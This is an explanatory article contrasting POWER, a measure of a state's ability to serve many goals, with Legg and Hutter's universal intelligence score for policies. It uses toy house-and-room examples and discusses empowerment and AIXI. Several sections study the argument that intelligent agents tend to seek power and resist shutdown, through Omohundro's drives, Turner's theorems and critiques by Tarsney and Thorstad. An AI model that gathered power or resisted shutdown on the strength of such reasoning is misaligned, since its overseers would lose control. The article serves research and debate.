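# Power as a property of states and universal intelligence as a property of policies

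## Being able because of what you are and because of where you stand

POWER and universal intelligence are two measures, from the theory of artificial intelligence, of the ability to achieve many different goals. POWER, capitalized to distinguish it from the everyday word, is a property of a state, which is the situation an agent is in at a given moment, including any resources it holds. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2019) computes it from how well the best possible behaviour would do starting from that state, averaged over a range of goals. Universal intelligence is a property of a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) scores a policy by the reward it earns across all computable environments, with more weight on the simple ones.

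Both measures are relevant to a long-running argument about AI risk. Some researchers expect highly intelligent systems to gather resources and resist shutdown, whatever their final goals. Judging that claim requires knowing whether intelligence and power are separate things, and the usual informal definitions leave this unclear.

### The billion-dollar objection

Legg and Hutter based their measure on a definition of intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". On LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, a user named MichaelA objected in the post *“Intelligence” vs. other capabilities and resources* that a billion dollars would vastly increase MichaelA's ability to do this without affecting anything we normally call intelligence. The same is true of physical strength, good looks or powerful friends. MichaelA proposed that intelligence covers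 the capabilities that help an agent both choose plans that suit its values and carry them out, whereas money mostly helps it carry them out.

Alex Turner, the first author of the POWER paper, disagreed. Turner replied that having a billion dollars is "a stateful property" because it depends on how the world is, and that the only thing an agent brings to every environment is its ability to reason. Turner thought MichaelA had confused power, which is being "able to achieve goals in general in a fixed environment", with what Legg and Hutter measure, which is the ability to earn high reward across many environments.

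The reply works because the formal measure averages performance over many environments. The agent begins rich in some of them and penniless in others, and most have no money at all. Every policy is evaluated in the same environments, so none gains an advantage over another from its starting fortune.

MichaelA replied that this may work for wealth but not for charisma and physical strength, which we naturally think of as belonging to the person. Human intelligence is ultimately a feature of the physical body, just as strength is, so it is unclear why one should count as part of the agent and the other as part of its surroundings. MichaelA also pointed out that some of what we count as intelligence has rather narrow uses. Knowing when each US president was born and died helps with fewer goals than a billion dollars would have at any time between 1900 and 2020.

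Turner answered that Legg and Hutter's measure evaluates learning algorithms. An algorithm can be charismatic in a sense, if it has social skills built in or picks them up easily, but it makes no sense to call an algorithm physically strong. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto take the same view in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their standard textbook on reinforcement learning (the study of how agents learn from reward). They count a person's muscles and skeleton as part of the environment, because anything the agent cannot change at will lies outside it. But they also let the boundary depend on the purpose of the model. A driver's actions might be muscle twitches, pressure on the pedals, or choices of where to go. The strength of the driver's leg is part of the environment if the actions are muscle twitches, but part of the agent if the boundary is drawn further out.

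So Turner's answer depends on drawing a line between the agent and its environment, and Turner conceded that this line "gets fuzzier in an embedded context", where the agent is part of the world it acts on. MichaelA accepted that the definition works under these modelling assumptions, but noted that Legg and Hutter had also published the one-line version without them. I think the objection holds against that one-line version but not against the equation.

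The confusion is still common. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) described giving much the same definition of intelligence in conversation and being told that it would make the world's most powerful politicians its most intelligent people. He admitted that, by that definition, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. He argued that real power comes mostly from authority and from the trust that gets people to cooperate. In Turner's terms, such authority is a fact about the state. One commenter on the post held the state fixed and varied the person, asking whether the same president with ten more IQ points would be more effective.

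### A house with five rooms

A small example shows how the formal theory distinguishes the two kinds of ability. A robot stands in a corridor with a door to a closet on its left and a door to a hall on its right. Two more doors lead from the hall to a workshop and a garden. The robot cannot stay in the corridor or the hall. The closet, workshop and garden lock behind it, so it can never leave whichever one it enters.

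The *agent* is the program that picks the doors, and the *environment* is everything else, including the robot's wheels. The *state* is the room the robot is in, and the *actions* are the doors it can take. The *dynamics* are the rules that determine which room each action leads to. In this house each door always leads to the same room, but in general an action may lead to any of several states with different probabilities. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state, or gives each action a probability. "Go right, then enter the workshop" and "go right, then toss a coin" are both policies.

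Nothing so far makes any room better than another. That takes a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each state. Suppose the workshop pays 1 at every time step and the other rooms pay nothing. Since the robot will collect reward for ever, the total would be infinite, and the usual remedy is *discounting*: a reward that arrives t steps from now counts for γ^t times its face value, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The *value* of a policy from a given state is then the expected sum

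V = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

where s₀ is the present state, s₁ the next one, and so on. Take γ = 0.9. A robot that goes straight to the workshop arrives at step 2 and collects 0.81 + 0.729 + …, which comes to 8.1. The coin-tossing policy has half that value, 4.05, and a policy of turning left has value 0. The *optimal value* of the corridor under this reward function is the best of all these, 8.1.

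Discounting can change which action is best. Suppose the closet gives a reward of 0.5 per step and the workshop 0.6. At γ = 0.9, the workshop has the higher discounted return, 4.86 compared with 4.5. At γ = 0.5, the closet has the higher return, 0.5 compared with 0.3, because the robot reaches it one step sooner.

The next table lists optimal values at γ = 0.9 for three simple goals, each of which gives a reward of 1 for every step spent in a single room.

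| Room that pays | From the corridor | From the hall | From the closet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop | 8.1 | 9 | 0 |
| Garden | 8.1 | 9 | 0 |
| Closet | 9 | 0 | 10 |

A robot in the hall can do well at two of the three goals, and a robot in the closet at only one, even if both run the same program. That difference comes from where they stand, as with the billion dollars. The gap between 8.1 and 4.05 comes from the policies themselves, since both start in the same corridor with the same goal and one chooses better.

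In this house the best policy already has the map and the goal built into it. Legg and Hutter's policies instead choose each action based on the whole history of actions, observations and rewards, and have to learn from that history which actions bring reward. In their example, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and wins a dollar for a correct guess. With fair coins the best guess is always one head, which wins half the time. But if the coins land heads nine times in ten, guessing one wins only 18% of rounds and guessing two wins 81%. A policy that keeps count and adjusts will do well with either pair of coins, and this sort of adaptability raises a policy's universal intelligence.

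### Reward as a stand-in for a goal

Legg and Hutter represent an agent's goal by numerical rewards. They considered building the goal into the agent, but that would limit each agent to one goal. Explaining the goal in words would demand too much of the agent. Explanation doesn't work well on dogs either, so trainers give them treats, and a reward signal works the same way. The agent always aims to collect reward, but anything can earn that reward. Because the environment sends the reward, changing the goal in Legg and Hutter's framework means changing the environment. Turner and colleagues keep the reward function separate from the dynamics, so they can hold the dynamics fixed and ask about every possible goal.

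Both choices rest on what Sutton and Barto call the reward hypothesis, the idea that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of some numerical signal. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) sets out several ways this falls short. One is that a reward of 7 means nothing by itself. If the workshop gave a reward of 2 instead of 1, the optimal value would double and the best policy would stay the same. Anyone who averages over goals therefore has to choose a scale first. Legg and Hutter cap the total reward in any environment at 1, and Turner and colleagues draw their rewards from a bounded range.

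Some goals also cannot be expressed by a reward function that depends only on the present situation. Abel and Ho describe a theorem to this effect about sets of acceptable policies, and a toy case shows why. Suppose a robot walks back and forth between two rooms and holds up a red or a green card in each. Its owner does not care which colour it uses as long as it uses the same one in both rooms. Whatever rewards we assign to the four combinations of room and card, the values of the two single-colour policies add up to the same total as the values of the two mixed policies, because both totals contain the same four rewards. So the two acceptable policies cannot both beat the two unacceptable ones. Legg and Hutter's environments can avoid this limit because their rewards may depend on the whole history. In Turner's framework, the state would have to include a memory of the last card.

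Abel and Ho list other goals that simple rewards cannot capture, including those of a risk-averse agent and those of a *satisficer*, an agent content with any outcome that is good enough. Leaving out satisficers matters for questions about power, because a satisficing robot that already gets enough reward in the closet has no reason to prefer the hall, however many rooms lie beyond it.

### Three ways to read the question

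If a policy has a high universal intelligence score, must its choices tend towards states with high POWER? Discussions of this question often use the word "drive". Steve Omohundro introduced it to the debate in *The basic AI drives* (2008), where he used it for "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he traced such tendencies to the fact that most goals require physical and computational resources. In what follows, a drive is a regular tendency of a policy's choices towards high-POWER states, and the term does not imply that the agent desires power. Turner and colleagues likewise define power-seeking by where an action leads. A robot that turns right to reach the garden seeks power in this sense, although it has no use for the workshop.

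The definition of POWER does not by itself make the answer yes. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) quotes the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's remark that power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition". POWER is an average of how well an agent could do, which lends the remark some support, but a state can have the higher average and still be worse for most goals. In the table, the hall averages 6 over the three goals and the closet about 3.3. If the closet goal paid 3 per step instead of 1, the closet's average would rise to 10, yet the hall would still be better for two of the three goals. Even a definition that made power useful for every goal would not imply that a given policy pursues it.

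A more substantial claim is that intelligent agents would seek power under most goals. Tarsney makes this precise by imagining an agent whose final goals are drawn at random, with no outcome favoured over any other. In the house, if each of the three locking rooms is equally likely to be the best and the robot is patient enough, it will turn right two times out of three. Tarsney finds some truth in the general claim but doubts that it predicts much, because one often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. The claim is more predictive when the agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

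A theorem about optimal policies is also not yet a theorem about policies with high universal intelligence. Turner and colleagues treat optimal policies as a reasonable formal version of "highly intelligent agents", but "go right, then enter the garden" is an optimal policy for one goal in one house and would earn very little reward in most other environments.

Finally, the systems that people actually build do not get their goals from a random draw. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that power would help to achieve many goals from the claim that agents will pursue it. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law matter too. A defender of the power-seeking argument could rightly reply that these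 scruples are further goals, which a complete reward function would include. But whether agents seek power then depends on which goals training produces, and counting possible reward functions cannot settle that. Turner and colleagues left the step from optimal policies to learned ones for future work. Thorstad adds that the amount of power also matters, since most people want their monthly pay, few would rob a bank for more, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity.

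## How a state gets a power score

Thorstad's point about the amount of power assumes that power is a quantity, and POWER is a way to measure it. Turner came to POWER through a puzzle about side effects. Turner told the podcast AXRP (2021) that an earlier project had tried to stop an agent from doing damage its designers had forgotten to forbid, such as shoving a box into a corner where nobody could get it out. The project penalised the agent for changing its own ability to pursue a set of randomly generated goals. Agents trained this way also seemed to stay able to do what the designers really wanted, although nobody had told them what that was. In follow-up work, a single random goal was enough. Turner's intuitive explanation was that abilities tend to go together. For example, a dead agent can achieve neither of two goals, and a faster one can probably achieve both more easily. The POWER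 paper was an attempt to find out what about the structure of the world makes this so.

### From one goal to an average

In the five-room house, the robot can leave only the corridor and the hall. To score a room, Turner and colleagues hold the dynamics fixed and draw a reward function at random. The simplest way is to draw each room's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Suppose one draw gives the closet 0.5, the hall 0.1, the workshop 0.8 and the garden 0.3, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. A robot in the closet collects 0.5 at every step forever, for a discounted total of 5. A robot in the hall does best by collecting 0.1 and then moving to the workshop, for a total of 7.3. These totals are the two rooms' optimal values under this reward function. Their *average optimal values*, taken over many draws, are 5 for the closet and 6.5 for the hall.

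*Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* (Markov decision processes, the standard model of states, actions and rewards) is Turner's informal companion to the paper. It describes this averaging as taking place behind a "veil of ignorance" about the reward function. Only the person computing the score is ignorant, since the robot knows its goal in every draw.

Average optimal value already ranks the hall above the closet, but Turner and colleagues saw two problems with it. It includes the reward for the starting room, which the robot can't control. In the draws above, this adds 0.5 to every room on average, so the ranking stays the same. But if one room always had a high reward, a robot would look powerful just because it happened to start there. Average optimal value also grows without limit as γ approaches 1. At γ = 0.99 the closet averages 50 and the hall 66.5, and at γ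 = 0.999 they average 500 and 666.5, although the robot has the same doors in both cases.

So Turner and colleagues subtract the starting reward and rescale:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the optimal value at state s, R(s) is the reward for starting in s, and the average is over the draws of R. The scaling factor comes from discounting. Rewards from the next step onwards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). Dividing by that sum turns a total into an average reward per step, so with these draws POWER lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9 we divide by 9, so the closet scores (5 − 0.5)/9, or 1/2, and the hall scores (6.5 − 0.5)/9, or 2/3. Any other γ gives the same two scores.

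The corridor's score depends on γ. When γ is near 0, only the reward in the next room matters, so the robot has two options, the closet and the hall, and the corridor's POWER is about 2/3. When γ is near 1, the reward collected on the way through the hall hardly matters. The robot is in effect choosing among the three rooms that lock, and the corridor's POWER is close to 3/4. At γ = 0.9 the score is 0.73. Turner's companion post uses a game with the same layout, in which the player can eat candy now or wait and then choose between a chocolate bar and a hug.

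### Where the fractions come from

A dead end scores 1/2 because a single uniform draw between 0 and 1 averages 1/2. If the agent can pick the better of two draws, it gets 2/3 on average, because the chance that both draws fall below a number x is x², which gives the larger draw a mean of 2/3. With n draws, the mean of the largest is n/(n + 1), so a second option raises the score from 0.5 to 0.67, while a tenth raises it only from 0.90 to 0.91. No state can score more than the average of the highest reward in the environment. A state reaches that maximum if the agent can get from it to every state in one step and stay there.

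Turner and colleagues illustrate the formula with three small cases. One is a dead end. In another, which we can call the *open* state, the agent can stay put or move to a second state and stay there. In the third, the *tethered* state, the agent can stay put or visit a second state, but it has to come straight back after each visit.

| State | POWER | At γ = 0.5 | At γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead end | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
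| Tethered | (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ) | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Open | 2/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

We can understand the tethered formula by following the agent step by step. At step 1 it can be in whichever of the two states has the higher reward, which averages 2/3. At step 2 it is back where it started, whether it left or not, and the reward there averages 1/2. The pattern then repeats. Because of discounting, the odd steps get a share 1/(1 + γ) of the total weight and the even steps get γ/(1 + γ). At γ = 0.5 the shares are 2/3 and 1/3, which gives a score of 0.61. As γ approaches 1, the shares become equal and the score falls towards 7/12, or about 0.58.

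A state's POWER depends on the discount rate γ, which sets how much the future counts. In Turner's example, two roommates agree that one will pick today's ice cream shop and the other will decide where they live next year. The first roommate has more POWER if γ is close to 0, and the second has more if γ is close to 1.

### Which goals to average over

The score also depends, much more strongly, on the distribution of goals. Suppose we know that the robot's goal gives a reward of 1 in the closet and 0 everywhere else. The closet then has a POWER of 1, the highest possible, and the hall has 0. Turner and colleagues point out that the dead end in their example becomes the most powerful state in the same way. If the right distribution can make a dead end powerful, it is unclear what it means to say that dead ends give an agent little power.

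Two states can be compared by shuffling which states get which rewards and counting how often each state has more POWER. In the house, the single reward could be in any of the five rooms. The closet has more POWER than the hall when the reward is in the closet, and the hall has more when the reward is in the workshop or the garden. If the reward is in the corridor or the hall, both score 0, because the robot can never go back to either room and the formula subtracts whatever reward it is collecting at the start. The hall therefore has more POWER than the closet in two cases and less in one.

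Turner and colleagues define "most" by counts like this. One state has at least as much POWER as another for *most* distributions if, whatever distribution we start from, at least as many of its relabellings give the first state more POWER as give the second more. Ties count for neither state, so "most" can mean an even split.

They then prove that a state with more options has at least as much POWER in this sense. An option is a record of how much discounted time a policy spends in each state. One state has a copy of another's options if swapping the names of some states turns each of the second state's options into one of the first's. Options that are never the single best choice for any goal need no copy. For example, an agent that could stay in either of two states never does strictly better by alternating between them, so alternating needs no copy.

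The proof is easiest to see with the dead end and the open state. If a distribution gives the dead end more POWER, swapping the rewards of the two states gives the open state more. After the swap, an agent in the open state can stay put and get everything the dead end used to offer, while an agent in the dead end gets only what staying in the open state used to offer, which was less. Every distribution that favours the dead end therefore has its own partner that favours the open state, so the distributions favouring the dead end can never outnumber those favouring the open state.

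The hall does not meet this strict condition. It lacks a copy of the closet's options, because a robot can stay in the closet forever but has to leave the hall after one step. The hall still comes out ahead in the count above, and a separate result for γ = 1 covers cases like it by ignoring the states an agent only passes through. The count also compares only two states at a time. Most relabellings favour the open state over the tethered one, and most favour the tethered one over the dead end, but these need not be the same relabellings, so the full ranking may hold for fewer than half of them.

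If every state's reward comes independently from the same distribution, relabelling changes nothing and the result becomes a plain inequality. For other distributions, the result depends on what "most" means. *Categorical-measure-theoretic approach to optimal policies tending to seek power*, a post by a sympathetic critic, argues that Turner and colleagues chose the wrong meaning. "For most distributions" would ordinarily refer to the whole space of distributions, but they count only within each family of relabellings, and their relabellings ignore how the states are connected. The critic would prefer a broad prior over all distributions, but that space is infinite-dimensional and has no uniform measure. The critic tries two substitutes, but both are uninformative.

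The complaint about families seems the weaker of the two. Suppose a prior treats all states alike, so that relabelling the states in a distribution never changes the distribution's probability. Then, among the distributions in each family that favour one state over the other, those favouring the state with more options have at least half of the probability. The same is true of the whole space when the families are added up. But there may be good reasons not to treat all states alike. Someone who writes a reward function for a cleaning robot wants clean floors, and would not be equally happy with a version that swapped the rewards for clean and dirty ones. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some relabellings may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

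### Empowerment, a measure without goals

An older measure avoids the choice of goals altogether. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, begin by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew or not. Most people would say yes even if they have no bottle to open, and the same goes for being rich, healthy and free. What these have in common, they suggest, is that they keep options open. *Empowerment*, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, expresses this in terms of information:

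Empowerment(s) = max I(A; S′)

Here A is a sequence of n actions the agent takes starting in state s, and S′ is what its sensors register afterwards. I is the mutual information between A and S′, which measures how many bits of information the actions provide about the sensor readings. The maximum is taken over all probability distributions over action sequences. Empowerment is therefore the capacity of a communication channel from the agent's actions to its later perceptions.

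If nothing happens by chance, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can be in after n steps. In the house, the closet has 0 bits and the hall has 1. The corridor has 1 bit for n = 1 and log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, for n = 2. Salge and colleagues equate zero empowerment with the agent's death.

Turner and colleagues object that someone has to choose n, and that the choice can matter a great deal. For example, suppose a robot that has to move at every step starts in a lobby with two side rooms, each of which leads straight back to the lobby. The lobby has 1 bit of empowerment when n is odd, because the robot can end up in either side room, and 0 bits when n is even, because the robot is always back in the lobby. The value keeps alternating as n grows. The lobby's POWER, which has the same formula as the tethered state's, settles at 7/12 as γ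 approaches 1.

Empowerment can also fail to measure control over the route. Suppose a traveller has lunch at a café or a diner and then spends the rest of the trip at a hotel or a campsite. In one town, the road from the café leads only to the hotel, and the road from the diner leads only to the campsite. In another town, both roads fork. In both towns, the traveller could be in either of two places after one step, and either of two after two steps, so empowerment is 1 bit. But someone who wants the café and then the campsite can have both only in the second town. With uniform rewards and γ = 0.5, POWER is about 0.62 in the first town and 0.67 in the second. Turner and colleagues make the same point with a similar pair of environments.

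They grant that measuring influence over the whole path instead of the end point could fix this. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, use such a measure, which would give the second town 2 bits and the first still only 1. But they show that it has another problem. In their example, a robot controls which parts of the environment respond to a person who has four possible goals. The robot can block all four goals and give the person a board of seven switches unrelated to them. At each of three steps the person can flip one switch or none, which makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible paths, or 9 bits of empowerment. If the robot instead freezes the switches and lets the person reach any of the goals, there are only 13 possible paths, or 3.7 bits. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment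 would therefore block the goals and provide the switches.

POWER does not automatically do better here. If every state gets an independent random reward, some reward functions will favor particular patterns of switches, so the board will look valuable. The advantage of POWER is that we can restrict the distribution of reward functions to goals somebody might actually have.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the two approaches in 1,000 random environments, each with 50 states, where every outcome was a possible goal and a single action determined the outcome. They ranked the states by empowerment, and also by a quantity that increases with the average chance of attaining a goal. (In a one-step world, that average is the same as POWER for goals that each reward a single outcome.) The rank correlation was 0.58, so the two rankings put roughly four out of five pairs of states in the same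 order. The measures therefore often rank states differently even in environments without useless switches.

A theorem in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) connects the two ideas. It uses *effective* empowerment, which depends on how the agent actually behaves instead of taking the maximum. If the agent is patient enough, its average reward over many goals is at least a constant times the square root of its effective empowerment. This is only a lower bound, so low empowerment does not imply low reward. The theorem assumes that goals are spread evenly over all states, that the agent can eventually reach every state, and that it tends to choose better actions more often. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) adapts the bound to justify using empowerment as a proxy for the power of language-model agents. The theorem does not cover people who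 care about four outcomes and no switches, because their goals are not spread evenly over all states.

### Power that nobody has used yet

Both measures are about what an agent could do, whether or not it does it. Turner and colleagues chose this deliberately for POWER. They follow the *dispositional* view, on which power is a capacity to bring about outcomes, and cite Faridun Sattarov's book *Power and Technology* for it. On this view, what counts as a resource depends on where the agent is. Turner notes that banknotes would be little use to someone living alone near Alpha Centauri. Turner also asks whether a clown who steals millions from organised crime and then burns the money has gained power. In terms of POWER, it is a complete answer to say that the theft led to a state with a higher score and burning the money led to one with a lower score.

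POWER treats other agents as part of the environment. When Turner applies it to tic-tac-toe, the opponent follows a fixed policy that is built into the dynamics. A position's score therefore depends on that opponent and must be recalculated for a different one. Much of what we ordinarily call power is over other people, who may resist, bargain or change their minds. Turner and colleagues say they do not yet formally understand whether or when an agent that seeks POWER takes power away from others.

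The definition also leaves out how hard it is to find the best policy. Turner and colleagues point out that there is a policy under which you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win the lottery. In their appendix, they therefore give a variant that replaces the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows about.

Some later measures of human power use a model of how people actually behave. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) scores a person by how well they could attain each of many possible goals under such a model. Someone who can achieve any one of k goals with certainty scores log₂ k, just as empowerment gives log₂ k for k reachable states in a deterministic world. The two measures differ when people make mistakes. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) explains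 that empowerment corresponds to a fully rational actor, whereas a measure based on modelled behaviour can reflect limited rationality. POWER in its standard form also assumes full rationality, so a novice and a grandmaster facing the same opponent from the same chess position have the same POWER.

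## How a policy gets an intelligence score

Unlike POWER, which scores states, universal intelligence scores policies. Legg and Hutter write a policy's score as Υ (the Greek capital letter upsilon) and calculate it from the reward the policy earns in each environment.

### Reward in a single environment

In each cycle, the environment μ sends an observation and a reward, and the policy π returns an action. The outputs of both μ and π can depend on the whole history and on chance.

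Anyone adding up the rewards has to decide how much late ones should count. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per cycle with one that explores for 80 cycles, earning 0.2 per cycle on average, and then earns 1 per cycle. The first agent leads 90 to 36 after 100 cycles, but the explorer leads 936 to 900 after 1,000.

POWER deals with this through the discount rate γ, but Legg and Hutter wanted a single measure with no dial to set. At γ = 0.95 an agent looks only about 20 cycles ahead, and whatever γ we choose, some task will need more foresight. So they drop γ and admit only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1. Each environment's own schedule of payments then settles how much the future matters there. The value of a policy in an environment is simply

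V(π, μ) = expected value of r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …

which always lies between 0 and 1.

Because the goal is part of the environment, the policy has to learn it from the rewards. This makes it hard to distinguish failing at a task from failing to learn what the task is, a problem Legg and Hutter know from animal experiments. They also admit that putting the goal in the environment is a simplification. The universe doesn't assign rewards to particular agents, and a person who touches something hot feels the pain inside their own body. A more accurate model would have a separate goal system that interprets the state of the world and rewards the agent accordingly. Legg and Hutter include that system in the environment for convenience.

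### How much each environment counts

Legg and Hutter include every environment whose probabilities a program can compute. These environments can involve chance, since a program can compute the probability of heads without being able to predict the toss. This requirement excludes environments that no computer could run as a test, most of which would have little structure for an agent to learn.

Infinitely many environments remain, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter choose the weights using Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Someone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test will answer 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, and its fifth is 58. The test counts 10 as correct because the rule behind it is simpler.

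Occam's razor sometimes gives the wrong answer. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner points to one $10 note after another and asks "Yes or no?", handing over the note whenever the player says yes. By the thirteenth note any sensible player says yes, but this time the questioner shoots the player. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might have said no and lived. Legg and Hutter still count yes as the more intelligent answer, because intelligence means choosing what is most likely to succeed given what one knows. They therefore want weights under which using the razor gives better results on average.

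To measure simplicity they use *Kolmogorov complexity*, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object on a chosen *reference machine*. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. A typical random string has no program much shorter than itself. An environment's weight is 2 to the power of minus its complexity, so each extra bit halves the weight. An environment of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one of 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Multiplying each value by its weight and adding everything up gives the full definition:

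Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all the permitted environments μ.

A complex environment can still be easy. If it gave the maximum reward whatever the agent did, doing nothing would be an optimal policy. Legg and Hutter agree that it is natural to call a problem difficult when its simplest good solution is complex. But they weight each environment by its own complexity, because Occam's razor is a rule for choosing between descriptions of the world, including the parts that don't affect reward.

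Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, complains that simple, uninteresting environments dominate Legg and Hutter's measure, and would use the complexity of the solution instead of the complexity of the environment. The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, reject the appeal to Occam's razor. They find the word "simplicity" vague and know of no serious basis for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be real.

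Kolmogorov complexity makes "simplicity" precise once we have picked a reference machine. Some preference for simplicity is also unavoidable if the weights are to have a finite total. Only finitely many environments have programs below any given length, so the environments beyond some length must share very little of that total. But a finite total doesn't require the weight to halve with every added bit, and Dominitz and Manski have a point there.

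Unequal weights also allow Legg and Hutter to rank policies. The "no free lunch" theorems show, roughly, that no method beats any other on average if every possible problem counts equally. Some critics concluded that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter replied that the theorems do not apply because their measure weights problems unequally.

### The playground slide

One of Legg and Hutter's example environments is a playground slide. An agent at the bottom can rest or climb. In cycle k, resting gives a reward of 2^(−k−4) and climbing gives none. An agent at the top slides back down in the next cycle whatever it does, and sliding in cycle k gives a reward of 2^(−k). The rewards shrink over time so that their total stays below 1.

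| Cycle | Always rest | Always climb |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/32 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/64 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1/128 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/256 | 1/16 |
| All cycles | 1/16 | 1/3 |

Climbing brings more than five times as much reward as resting, but only an agent that considers more than the next reward will choose it. Legg and Hutter describe a simple learner that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward after which observations. It takes the action that looks best 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. This learner stays at the bottom except when a random choice sends it up the slide, and giving it a longer memory does not help. A planner that adds up its estimates of the next two rewards will climb.

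If they already know how the slide works, the planner earns about 0.32 in total and the short-sighted learner about 0.08. An agent that tosses a coin at every step earns 0.23, nearly three times as much as the learner, because it climbs half the time. So a policy can have a higher overall score than another and still do worse in a particular environment, even a very simple one.

The shrinking rewards also penalise slow learning. An agent that took ten cycles to understand the slide would have only about a thousandth of the reward left to earn.

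### From a random agent to AIXI

Legg and Hutter use agents like these to check that Υ ranks policies sensibly. The table lists the agents from lowest to highest score.

| Agent | How it chooses | What holds it back |
|---|---|---|
| Random agent | Every action is equally likely | It exploits no pattern |
| Deep Blue | It plays chess | It can do nothing else |
| Simple learner | It usually takes the action that has paid best after the present observation | It ignores its own earlier actions |
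| Learner with memory | It does the same using the last two cycles | It considers only the next reward |
| Planner | It usually maximises the next two rewards | It looks no further ahead |
| AIXI | It weighs every computable environment and every possible future | No computer can run it |

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that played chess at world-champion level, scores lower than a learning program that only keeps a table. If the shortest program for chess, including an opponent, is 1,000 bits long, perfect play adds at most 2^(−1000) to Deep Blue's score, a number with 301 zeros between the decimal point and the first nonzero digit. The table-keeping program gains far more, about 0.00001, by earning 0.01 more than Deep Blue in a single 10-bit environment.

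Memory helps in environments such as one that rewards the agent whenever its action differs from its previous one. The best policy is to alternate between "up" and "down", but the simple learner never finds it because its table doesn't record its previous action.

Legg and Hutter argue informally for this order, reasoning that each learner can adapt to everything the previous one could, and more. But a longer memory needs a bigger table, which takes longer to fill, so an agent with a longer memory could earn less reward early on. They put the random agent last among agents that are not trying to do badly, but in the alternating game it would beat an agent that always chose "up", which would earn nothing while the random agent got about half the available reward. They do not know where humans would rank, but suggest that humans might not score highly compared with some learning algorithms,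 since much of the human brain is specialised for human senses.

AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined some years earlier, has the maximum score. It starts with the same weights over environments as Υ. At each step it adjusts them according to how well each environment accounts for the history so far, considers every possible future, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, gives a short proof that no policy can score higher. A policy's weighted values add up to its expected reward in one mixed environment, where each weight serves as the chance of facing the corresponding environment. AIXI is by definition the best policy for that mixture. Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that AIXI has the maximum score only for its own reference machine.

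Legg and Hutter derived Υ from an ordering of policies that Hutter had built to match AIXI's equations, so AIXI's maximum score is not independent evidence that Υ measures intelligence. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter said he believed the ordering was reliable, but he had no proof.

The policy with the best average score also may not get the best result in every environment. Legg and Hutter wrote that AIXI converges to optimal performance in any environment where a general agent can. Other researchers went further and conjectured that AIXI would learn to act optimally in any computable environment, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reports that this is false in general. Leike's thesis describes one reason, which Laurent Orseau called the "good enough effect". At some point, AIXI stops exploring because it expects to get more reward from its current strategy.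 If a better option becomes available later, AIXI may never find it.

The thesis also shows that every policy scores strictly between 0 and 1, because one computable environment always gives the maximum reward and another always gives none. The lowest score belongs to a version of AIXI that minimises reward. Doing as badly as possible is just as hard as doing as well as possible, because swapping high rewards for low ones turns one task into the other.

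### What the score does not look at

Υ depends only on what a policy does and what reward follows. The philosopher Ned Block objected to the Turing test, which judges a machine by its conversation, because a huge table of ready-made answers could pass it without real intelligence. Legg and Hutter accept that such a table could also score highly on Υ. They do not see this as a problem, because they want a machine that works well in a wide range of environments. Leike's thesis uses a similar table to prove that a computable policy can come as close as we like to AIXI's score, though none can reach it. The table stores what AIXI would do in the first k steps, where k is large enough that later rewards hardly count.

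The score also ignores the computing power a policy uses. Legg and Hutter point out that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain is smaller.

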